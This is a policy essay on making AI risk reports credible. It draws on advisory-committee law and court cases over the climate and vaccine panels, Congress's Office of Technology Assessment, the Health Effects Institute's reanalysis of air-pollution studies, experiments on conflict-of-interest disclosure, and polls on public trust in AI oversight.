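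Agreeing on tests beforehand helps when the results will arrive soon. Before testing a safeguard, an AI company and its critics could agree on how many attempts the critics will get to break it and what success rate would count as failure. That could settle their disagreement about the safeguard, but they could not use the same method to settle one about the chance of extinction by 2100.

A duty to answer critics works poorly if the people who made the mistakes decide whether their answers are good enough. Rasmussen's team replied to comments in a long appendix and left many of the errors in place. The NRC later had to answer publicly to Congress for a review written by others. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of disputed air-pollution research, which the next section describes, also had people other than the original researchers do the checking. Team B's report, by contrast, was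 secret, and its alarming conclusions leaked to the press long before the public could examine the reasoning.

The NRC's rule that nobody could have the study without the review would be easy to copy. Anthropic could attach METR's review to every copy of its Risk Report, with a reply to each criticism, so that readers would see where METR disagreed with the company's conclusions.

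## Balanced panels and independent mandates: what their records show

The committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study did its job well, even though one of the study's leaders helped choose the reviewers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to make good reviews depend less on luck. It applies to most groups of outsiders that federal officials set up to advise them. Each committee has to file a charter that defines its task and follow rules on announcing its meetings and opening them to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

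Two clauses deal with bias (U.S. Code, 2024). Under the first, the mix of members must be "fairly balanced", judged by their opinions and by the committee's tasks. The second requires that its advice not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest", so the official who appoints a committee counts as a possible source of bias, just as an industry does.

### How far courts enforce balance

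Fair balance does not require equal numbers, and the Act does not list which views count. The Act is even less clear about committees that agencies create themselves. The National Academies point out that the two clauses apply to those committees only "to the extent they are applicable", a phrase Congress never defined.

Courts have therefore been reluctant to enforce the rule. Walters explains in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that courts generally refuse to rule on balance or defer heavily to the agency, saying the text gives them no standard to apply. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008), Judge Smith wrote for a federal appeals court in the western states that it could not review whether trade committees were balanced.

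The federal appeals court in Boston has been more willing to hear such cases. In 2020 it let scientists challenge an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) directive that barred people with EPA research grants from the agency's committees. Whether anyone can enforce the rule depends partly on where they sue. This may help explain why opponents of the Trump administration took two later disputes, over climate and vaccines, to judges in Massachusetts.

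Agencies can also avoid conflict-of-interest checks through the labels they give members. Officials review the interests of experts they appoint as temporary government employees, but not those of "representatives", who are there to speak for a group. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives of their field, so an expert given the wrong label could escape review.

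### The Climate Working Group

In spring 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five authors to write a report on climate science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). They were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for disputing mainstream conclusions about climate change. Around the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment.

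The authors had about two months to write a draft. They agreed to the work on the condition that no official would edit it, and Wright wrote in the foreword that he had exerted no control over their conclusions. Both statements may well be true, but a sponsor who knows what five people think before appointing them has little need to edit their text. A guarantee of editorial independence, such as the one AI evaluators now ask for, does not prevent this selection effect.

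The report, published in July, concluded that warming from carbon dioxide would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed, that drastic cuts in emissions might do more harm than good, and that American cuts alone would have an effect on the climate too small to detect. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases.

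More than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered in September with a review of over 400 pages. They found that the report used evidence selectively, misrepresented some of the research it cited and was not fit to inform policy. Two weeks later a National Academies committee, in a study the Academies funded themselves, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. These reviewers chose themselves or came from the scientific establishment that the five authors were criticising, so their number alone is weak evidence. But they identified errors page by page, which readers could check against the cited papers.

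#### The government's defence and the judgment

Two environmental groups sued the Energy Department in August 2025, arguing that it had secretly set up an unbalanced advisory committee. The department first argued that the five authors had met only to exchange facts, which the Act allows. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported that Judge William Young rejected this defence in September. The department had meanwhile dissolved the group and argued that there was nothing left to rule on, according to *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*. It later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

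In January 2026 Young ruled that the group had been an advisory committee and that the department had broken the law. The journalist Lisa Friedman noted that the department had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of views. Young therefore did not have to decide the harder question of what a fairly balanced climate panel would look like.

The remedy was also modest. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young found that releasing the records had made up for the information the groups had been denied. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. The judgment did not withdraw the report, which had been in circulation for six months, so a sponsor can apparently lose such a case and still get the report it wanted.

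### The vaccine advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He appointed the first replacements two days later.

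Kennedy (2025), in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, cited conflicts of interest as his reason for removing all ACIP members. Fox News reported that he promised the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for industry. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that he did not identify any conflicts among the removed members in his statement.

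Kennedy's second reason for the dismissals was that without them, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028, according to a passage quoted in *RFK Jr. Removes All 17 Members of Vaccine Advisory Committee* (Mitchell, 2025). His department said that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, as Good Morning America reported. Kennedy's complaint was reasonable, since an outgoing government can fill a panel with people it likes. But the same argument would let every new administration replace the whole committee, and members would then know that their seats depended on the next election.

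#### The ruling of March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new appointments. District Judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the challenge would probably succeed. He compared the members' experience with the committee's charter, which requires expertise in areas such as immunisation, vaccine research or vaccine safety, and did not try to work out the right mixture of opinions about vaccines.

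At most six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines, and Murphy had assumed that two of those six were qualified because they joined after the medical groups filed their motion. The other nine included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a cardiologist. The selection process also counted against Kennedy. It had traditionally taken about two years and included a wide call for candidates, but Kennedy's department made its first appointments in less than four months.

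Murphy suspended 13 appointments and three of the new committee's votes, including one to end the routine recommendation of a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative. He also suspended a January 2026 decision that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. The CDC, which is part of Kennedy's department, had made that change without consulting the committee, even though Kennedy had chosen its members.

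After finding that the committee probably lacked balance, Murphy did not rule on whether Kennedy had influenced it improperly. His order also did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed.

#### The appeal

Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue for the administration in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that courts may review only final decisions, and that appointing an adviser is not one. They say the appointments themselves did not injure the medical groups, because a recommendation has no effect until the CDC director adopts it. They also object that Murphy suspended more members than was necessary to restore balance, including some he had not found unqualified. They warn that other judges will start vetting the members of advisory committees throughout the government.

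That warning deserves some weight. Murphy reviewed the members' credentials one by one, and a judge with more unusual views of expertise could use the same method against a good committee. But if nobody can challenge an appointment, the balance rule has little force until after the committee has given its advice.

The administration did not appeal against the suspension of the votes or of the January decision. At a hearing on 6 October, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained in his order why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The committee had not met since March because it had too few members to vote. Georgetown Law's list of the filings, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, showed no decision by late October.

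Meanwhile, the CDC transferred authority over member nominations and appointments to Kennedy in April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House to appeal ruling blocking vaccine schedule changes*.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A balance rule is weak when one official appoints every member. Congress used a different arrangement for its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. The governing board had six senators and six representatives, and each party held half of each chamber's seats on the board, regardless of election results. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director to a six-year term, approved new studies and authorised the release of finished ones.

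The chairs of congressional committees usually requested the studies. Once the board approved a study, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel, often of 15 to 20 people from companies, universities, trade unions, campaign groups and other interested organisations. The panel commented on the plan and the drafts and pointed out evidence the staff had missed, but it did not vote on the text. Reports carried a notice that panel members did not necessarily endorse them and that OTA alone was responsible.

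This division of labour made it less important for panel members to agree. A chemical company and an environmental group could both check that the staff had understood their arguments, but neither could block a sentence until the other gave way. The drawback was that the staff's own leanings mattered more. OTA dealt with this partly by sending drafts to many outside reviewers, sometimes more than a hundred.

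Reports by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) typically described several policies that Congress could adopt, with the probable advantages and disadvantages of each, and recommended none. They still drew firm conclusions about facts. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to defend the country against Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had other experts review it and then refused to withdraw it.

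#### Neutrality as a survival strategy

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA was neutral because neutrality helped it survive. Expert agencies depend on politicians for money and work. An agency that serves a president has one main patron, so it gains by supporting that patron's policies. OTA had many patrons from both parties, who disagreed with one another. Taking sides would have pleased some of them and given the rest a reason to cut its budget.

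In its early years, critics saw OTA as an instrument of Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired its board, and this suspicion hurt its standing with Republicans. Under Gibbons, who became director in 1979, OTA responded by building relationships with members of both parties and avoiding recommendations.

Bimber's explanation is useful for designing other institutions because it doesn't depend on OTA's staff having been unusually fair-minded. It also fits the Climate Working Group and the new vaccine committee, each of which owed its existence to one cabinet secretary. But the history of one office can't prove the theory, and OTA's structure was less balanced than its board made it look. Democrats controlled the House for all but the last year of OTA's working life, so they chaired the House committees that requested studies. They probably influenced what OTA studied more than what it concluded.

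#### Why Congress stopped paying for it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to make government smaller, and they wanted to start with Congress. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said its reports often took too long to be useful in a legislative debate, and that other bodies, such as GAO and the National Academies, could do the work. Some conservatives still resented its reports on missile defence.

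Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had run a glass company, led an attempt to save the Office of Technology Assessment. The House voted at one point to keep some of its funding, but the final budget paid only for closing the office, which shut in September 1995.

Bimber thought that the savings mattered more as a symbol than as money, and that few individual members depended on OTA, because it had mostly served committees. Its neutrality had reduced opposition but won it few determined supporters. That strategy had worked for two decades while power in Congress was dispersed, but was less useful against a new majority whose leaders wanted a visible cut.

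GAO has since taken over part of OTA's job. In 2002 it produced a trial technology assessment on using biometrics for border security, and in 2019 it set up a larger science and technology team. Its assessments have covered generative AI, and many list policy options much as OTA's did. But GAO has no board split equally between the parties to choose its studies. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, which protects the office from electoral politics in a different way.

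### The Health Effects Institute

OTA answered to politicians who disagreed with each other. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Massachusetts, applies a similar idea to a regulator and the industry it regulates. In the late 1970s the EPA and vehicle makers disagreed about how harmful exhaust fumes were, and neither trusted research that the other had paid for. They set up HEI in 1980 and agreed to split its core costs equally. Its board is independent of both, and its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

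HEI's research committee selects and oversees projects. A separate review committee, which has no part in selecting them, examines each final report and publishes a commentary with it. HEI publishes results whether or not they please a sponsor, and it doesn't recommend policies.

The equal split matters because the two sponsors fear opposite mistakes. The car makers would lose most from an exaggerated risk, while the EPA could be embarrassed by research showing that its rules were unnecessary. If ten AI companies paid into a common fund, no single company could easily punish an evaluator, but all ten might still prefer a reassuring answer. The fund would resemble HEI only if half the money came from a funder with a different interest.

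Some of HEI's findings have favored engine makers and others have not. In 2015 it reported that rats exposed for most of their lives to exhaust from new diesel engines had not developed lung cancer. That year, an HEI panel also judged that two studies of workers exposed to older diesel exhaust were good enough to help regulators estimate its cancer risk.

#### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

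HEI's best-known test concerned fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on them, relying heavily on two studies, one from Harvard University and one that used data from the American Cancer Society. Both had followed large numbers of adults for years and compared death rates in places with dirtier and cleaner air.

Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not want to hand the data to opponents. They agreed to let HEI organise an independent reanalysis instead. HEI appointed one expert panel to choose and oversee the new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and a different panel reviewed the team's work.

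The team compared samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then repeated the calculations. The table shows how much higher the death rate was in the most polluted place than in the least polluted, after adjusting for differences such as age and smoking.

| Study | Adults compared | Original result | Reanalysis (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities, 1993 | About 8,000 in six cities | 26% | 28% |
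| American Cancer Society, 1995 | About 295,000 in 50 urban areas | 17% | 18% |

Krewski's team found some mistakes, including a programming error that had left out a little of the Harvard study's follow-up time, but none that changed the conclusions. The team then analysed the data in many other ways, and the link between particles and deaths held in most of them. The link was stronger among people with less education, and it weakened considerably when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, so the particles might have been only one harmful part of a mixture. The reanalysis could not correct faults in the original design because it used the same participants and much of the same pollution data.

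The EPA accepted the reanalysis as confirmation and continued to rely on both studies. A federal appeals court upheld the particle limits in 2002. Many opponents of the limits were not satisfied, because they still could not examine the data themselves. In 2013 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, subpoenaed the data. In January 2021 the first Trump administration completed a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data were not available for checking, but a judge threw it out within weeks.

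James Enstrom, an epidemiologist who had long doubted the link, obtained an early version of the Cancer Society data and reported in 2017 that he had found no significant effect. Krewski, along with the original researchers and others, replied that Enstrom had used poorer estimates of people's exposure. HEI had shown that the published numbers followed from the data, but people who wanted weaker rules did not accept this confidential check as a substitute for seeing the data.

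### Weak views, bargaining and budgets

Balance can make a poorly supported view look respectable. Suppose that 90 per cent of qualified specialists hold one view and 10 per cent another. A ten-member panel with five from each side gives the minority five times its share. Drawing ten specialists at random has the opposite problem, since the chance of getting nobody from the minority is

0.9¹⁰ = 35%

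A sponsor could reserve a seat or two for the minority and require the report to estimate how common each view is among specialists. That would have let the climate sceptics make their case without suggesting that most scientists agreed with them.

The method works only if people can agree on who counts as a specialist. Murphy could use a charter that listed the necessary expertise. AI risk has no such accepted list, and the forecasters in the 2023 project disagreed about who counted as a specialist. Many sceptics gave no weight to alignment researchers' views. A panel on AI would need to publish its criteria before it chose its members. Otherwise, the losing side could plausibly say that the sponsor had written the criteria to fit the members chosen.

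Members who represent an interest may also bargain instead of weighing evidence, as seems to have happened when the European expert group dropped its red lines. OTA kept representatives as advisers and had its staff do the writing. HEI keeps its sponsors out of scientific decisions. Either arrangement would have avoided the pressure for consensus on the UN panel, but neither removes the need to disclose interests, an issue on which the committee on genetically engineered crops drew criticism.

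Legal independence also does not guarantee funding. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, but it stopped funding the office, and later attempts to restore the money failed. In 2025, while GAO was investigating whether the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld funds, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, although the final budget kept it roughly level.

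HEI has to persuade two sponsors to keep paying, but if one withdrew, the other would be free to fund the research alone. That may be one reason the arrangement outlasted OTA by decades.

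## What makes readers believe or dismiss a risk report

Readers may reject an accurate risk report or believe an inaccurate one. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis confirmed the calculations in two air pollution studies, but many opponents of limits on particle pollution still rejected the studies. Team B predicted more than twice as many Soviet bombers as there turned out to be, yet its report encouraged officers who already feared the worst.

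Most readers of an AI risk report can't check the evidence, so they judge it partly by its source. That can be sensible. Suppose a company's own assessors pass 95 per cent of safe models but also 50 per cent of dangerous ones, while outside assessors are right about 80 per cent of both kinds. Each finding should then multiply a reader's odds as follows:

company finds the model safe: 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 in favour of safety

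company finds it dangerous: 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 in favour of danger

outsiders find either: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 in favour of what they found

With these invented figures, a reader should give less weight to the company's reassurance than to the outsiders', but more weight to its warning. Real readers don't know the error rates, and experiments suggest that they respond inconsistently to a report's sponsor.

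### Doctors who know who paid for a trial

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. Each doctor read three summaries, which differed in rigour, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and one named no funder.

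The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52). If 50 of every 100 doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about 34 would do so after a company trial. Rigour mattered more, since the odds were about three times as high for a very rigorous trial as for a middling one. But the doctors discounted company trials at every level of rigour, including large and well-designed ones. Darrow (2012) reports in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* that this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's methods should be a primary reason to believe it and its funding should not.

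The doctors had some good reasons to discount company trials. The Incidental Economist points out that a reader can't easily tell whether a sponsor withheld data, hid unfavourable trials or hired a ghostwriter. If companies do these things more often than other sponsors, it is rational to trust their trials less, though nobody knows by how much. The doctors also rated the methods of company trials as less rigorous, which is harder to defend because the summaries described the same methods.

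Two European experiments did not find the discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues used summaries of 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to versions that named no funder, named the company, or named the company and listed the authors' ties to it. Compared with no disclosure, confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when the company was named and 0.4 points lower when the authors' ties were also listed. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect only large effects. Some doctors who saw no funder may also have assumed that a company had paid.

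In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented drug for psychosis. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference well within chance. Yet when asked whether a drug company can influence a study's results, they agreed at an average of 8.0 out of 10. They apparently didn't apply this belief to the summary they had just read.

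This experiment also tested whether a finding against the sponsor's interest carries more weight. Half of the psychiatrists read that the new drug was better than an established one, and the others read that it was no better and had important side effects. The unfavourable result scored 0.81 points higher for credibility. By the reasoning in the example of the company's assessors, this gap should have been wider when a company had paid, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own drug. The gap was practically the same whether or not a company had paid (p = 0.99 for the difference between the gaps). However, the trial they read about had deliberate flaws and scored poorly in every version, so readers may have paid more attention to the flaws than to the funder.

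### Endorsements from political opponents

Research on political endorsements gives more support to the idea that surprising sources are persuasive. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) showed Americans corrections of misleading claims and varied who made them. Corrections from Republicans, speaking against their party's usual position, did the most to persuade readers that scientists agree about the human causes of climate change, though the gap between the parties narrowed only modestly. A Republican who contradicts other Republicans may be easier to recognise as a surprising source than a drug company that publishes a disappointing trial.

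An experiment on AI policy found that naming a familiar political opponent as a proposal's sponsor can reduce support for it. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight. The survey included a question about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Among Republicans, 59 per cent supported the plan when the question named no sponsor, but only 48 per cent did when it named Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who had suggested it. If about 280 Republicans saw each version, chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 points, so the 11-point drop is probably real. But the question concerned a policy, and Sanders's support for it was unsurprising, so the result does not show how Republicans would respond to a finding about danger, or to a warning from someone they expected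 to be reassuring.

Two experiments with news articles suggest other ways to make a report more believable. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that quoting experts raised the credibility of articles on every topic tested. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger showed 1,000 people political news with AI-generated credibility scores (*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, 2025). The scores affected readers' judgements more than likes and shares did, and altered the influence of partisan bias. Either method could just as easily make a false report more persuasive. An AI company whose model rated reports about AI risk would also have a conflict of interest.

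### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Assessors often respond to doubts about their independence by disclosing their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this protects the people who receive advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full. In it, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators, who were paid more for being accurate, saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate.

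Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimate was too high, and the estimator learned of this incentive in only one of the two groups. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
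| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values $4.00 higher when the estimator knew about the conflict. The average distance between estimates and advice grew by only about $2.50, an increase that was not statistically significant. The average estimate in the last row is almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset the estimators' tendency to undervalue the jars. Their errors on individual jars were larger than without disclosure, and they earned less.

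Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used house sale prices, which participants could judge better. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it, while those with no conflict suggested about $204,000. This time, listeners discounted the advice significantly. A later direct replication again found that disclosure made advice more biased. It found little effect on listeners' estimates, but in the combined results of the original and the replication, listeners were financially worse off with disclosure.

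Other experiments have produced conflicting results. One on financial advice found that disclosure hurt the adviser and did not lead to more exaggeration. Deck and Tracy let advisers build reputations in another coin-jar experiment, and concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, suggest why disclosure helped in several experiments. The advisers knew the right answer to within a narrow range, so bad advice was plainly a lie. In one experiment, the listener could punish a lying adviser with certainty. Real advisers usually have room for honest error, and many believe their own biased advice. Cain has an interest in defending the original experiments, but the argument fits AI risk well, because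 nobody could show that an assessor who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent was lying.

AI assessors should still disclose their interests, because otherwise readers wouldn't know there was anything to discount. Their situation is also different from that of the students, who earned a few dollars from strangers, while METR and similar groups publish under their own names for readers who include hostile experts. But the student experiments suggest that disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem, especially since the allegiance experiments found that experts can shift their judgements without noticing.

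A number can also influence readers who know they should ignore it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer or a low one, some read that it was random, and others saw only a vague warning. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who sees a company's risk estimate first may therefore stay close to it even after learning who produced it.

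### Whom Americans trust to judge AI

Democrats and Republicans are about equally worried about AI. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 U.S. adults, 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans considered it very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). The parties differed more in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. People with the least confidence in science as an institution were slightly more likely to see AI as very risky (53 per cent) than those with the most (48 per cent). A panel of scientists might therefore find it harder to reassure people with little confidence in science than to alarm them.

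Trust in the government depends on party and can change quickly. The table comes from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
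| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The most likely reason for the change is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. If so, a government evaluator could lose one party's trust and gain the other's after an election, even if its staff and methods stayed the same. Most people in both parties had little confidence in the government in 2026, so a reassuring report from a federal agency would face a sceptical public anyway.

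People may still prefer the government to a company. Verasight polled Americans while Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Trump administration. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30 per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic and more than half chose neither. Republicans favoured the government by 38 per cent to 9. Only 9 per cent of all respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

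Pollsters get different answers about whom people trust on AI depending on how they ask. *AI Governance*, by the AI policy group Fathom, reports that 71 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61 per cent trusted technology companies and 51 per cent trusted federal agencies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, while one in five people trusted nobody. Both sponsors have views on who should oversee AI, and a sponsor can affect a poll through the wording and the list of options, much as it can affect a risk assessment.

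In Verasight's survey, 91 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of Republicans wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful models. But people who want independent review may disagree about who counts as independent, as the forecasters in the 2023 project disagreed about alignment researchers.

#### International bodies and foreign governments

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 RAND survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Partnerships between several countries, and between government and business, came next, ahead of the American government and private firms, even though support for American leadership in AI was strong. Running an AI system differs from assessing its risks, but the answers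 suggest that Americans would not automatically dismiss a risk report because it came from an international panel.

Outside the United States, an American assessment may start at a disadvantage. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 per cent of adults across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, according to Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. But that figure ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece, so approval from the national government could help a report in one country and hurt it in another.

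### Research cited by both parties

Citations supplement surveys of whom people say they trust by showing which research political institutions use. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), compared documents from congressional committees and think tanks. Both the left and the right cited more research in 2021 than in 1995, but Democratic-controlled committees and left-leaning think tanks were significantly more likely to cite it than Republican-controlled committees and right-leaning think tanks. The two sides also cited different research.

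Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, examined the scientific papers cited in congressional documents and in publications from 121 think tanks. Of nearly 200,000 papers, only 6.7 per cent were cited by both political sides, according to Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine.

That figure may overstate the division. The documents contained about 425,000 citations, roughly two per paper. A paper cited only once cannot be counted as cited by both parties, however neutral it is. The overlap would therefore be low even if politicians ignored the politics of research, though probably not as low as 6.7 per cent.

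A citation also doesn't show that a committee believes a paper, since committees may cite papers to attack them or to support decisions they have already made. If the two parties' staff rely on different research, many of them may never read the same AI risk report in the first place. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote for both parties, but Congress closed it in 1995.

### Testing whether a balanced AI report persuades both sides

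None of these experiments tested whether having a balanced panel write an AI risk report, or having critics review it, makes people on both sides more likely to believe it. The polls suggest it might, but people who like the idea of independent review may still reject a conclusion they dislike.

Researchers could test this by giving Democrats and Republicans the same findings but varying who is said to have written them: company staff, a government centre, a balanced panel, or a balanced panel whose report includes a critical review. Readers would estimate the risk before and after reading. Half of them should receive a reassuring report and half an alarming one, because a panel that people believe only when it confirms their fears has not persuaded both sides.

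To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations within one party, the researchers would need about 392 people for each description. Detecting a difference of that size between the parties' responses would take twice as many, or 784. Four descriptions, two parties and two conclusions make 16 groups of 784, or about 12,500 people. That is more than twice the size of Pew's survey, but feasible online. Testing only two descriptions would halve the total.

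The researchers should also plant a serious error in some copies of the report. If a balanced panel's name made readers trust the faulty version as much as the sound one, the name would have made the report more credible without helping readers judge its accuracy. The critical review might help readers more, because it could point out the error.

Even a good result might not hold outside the experiment. Most people would first hear of a real report from a journalist, a politician or a company that had already decided what to say about it. A more realistic test would show some readers an attack on the authors before the report, such as a claim that donors or AI companies had chosen them.
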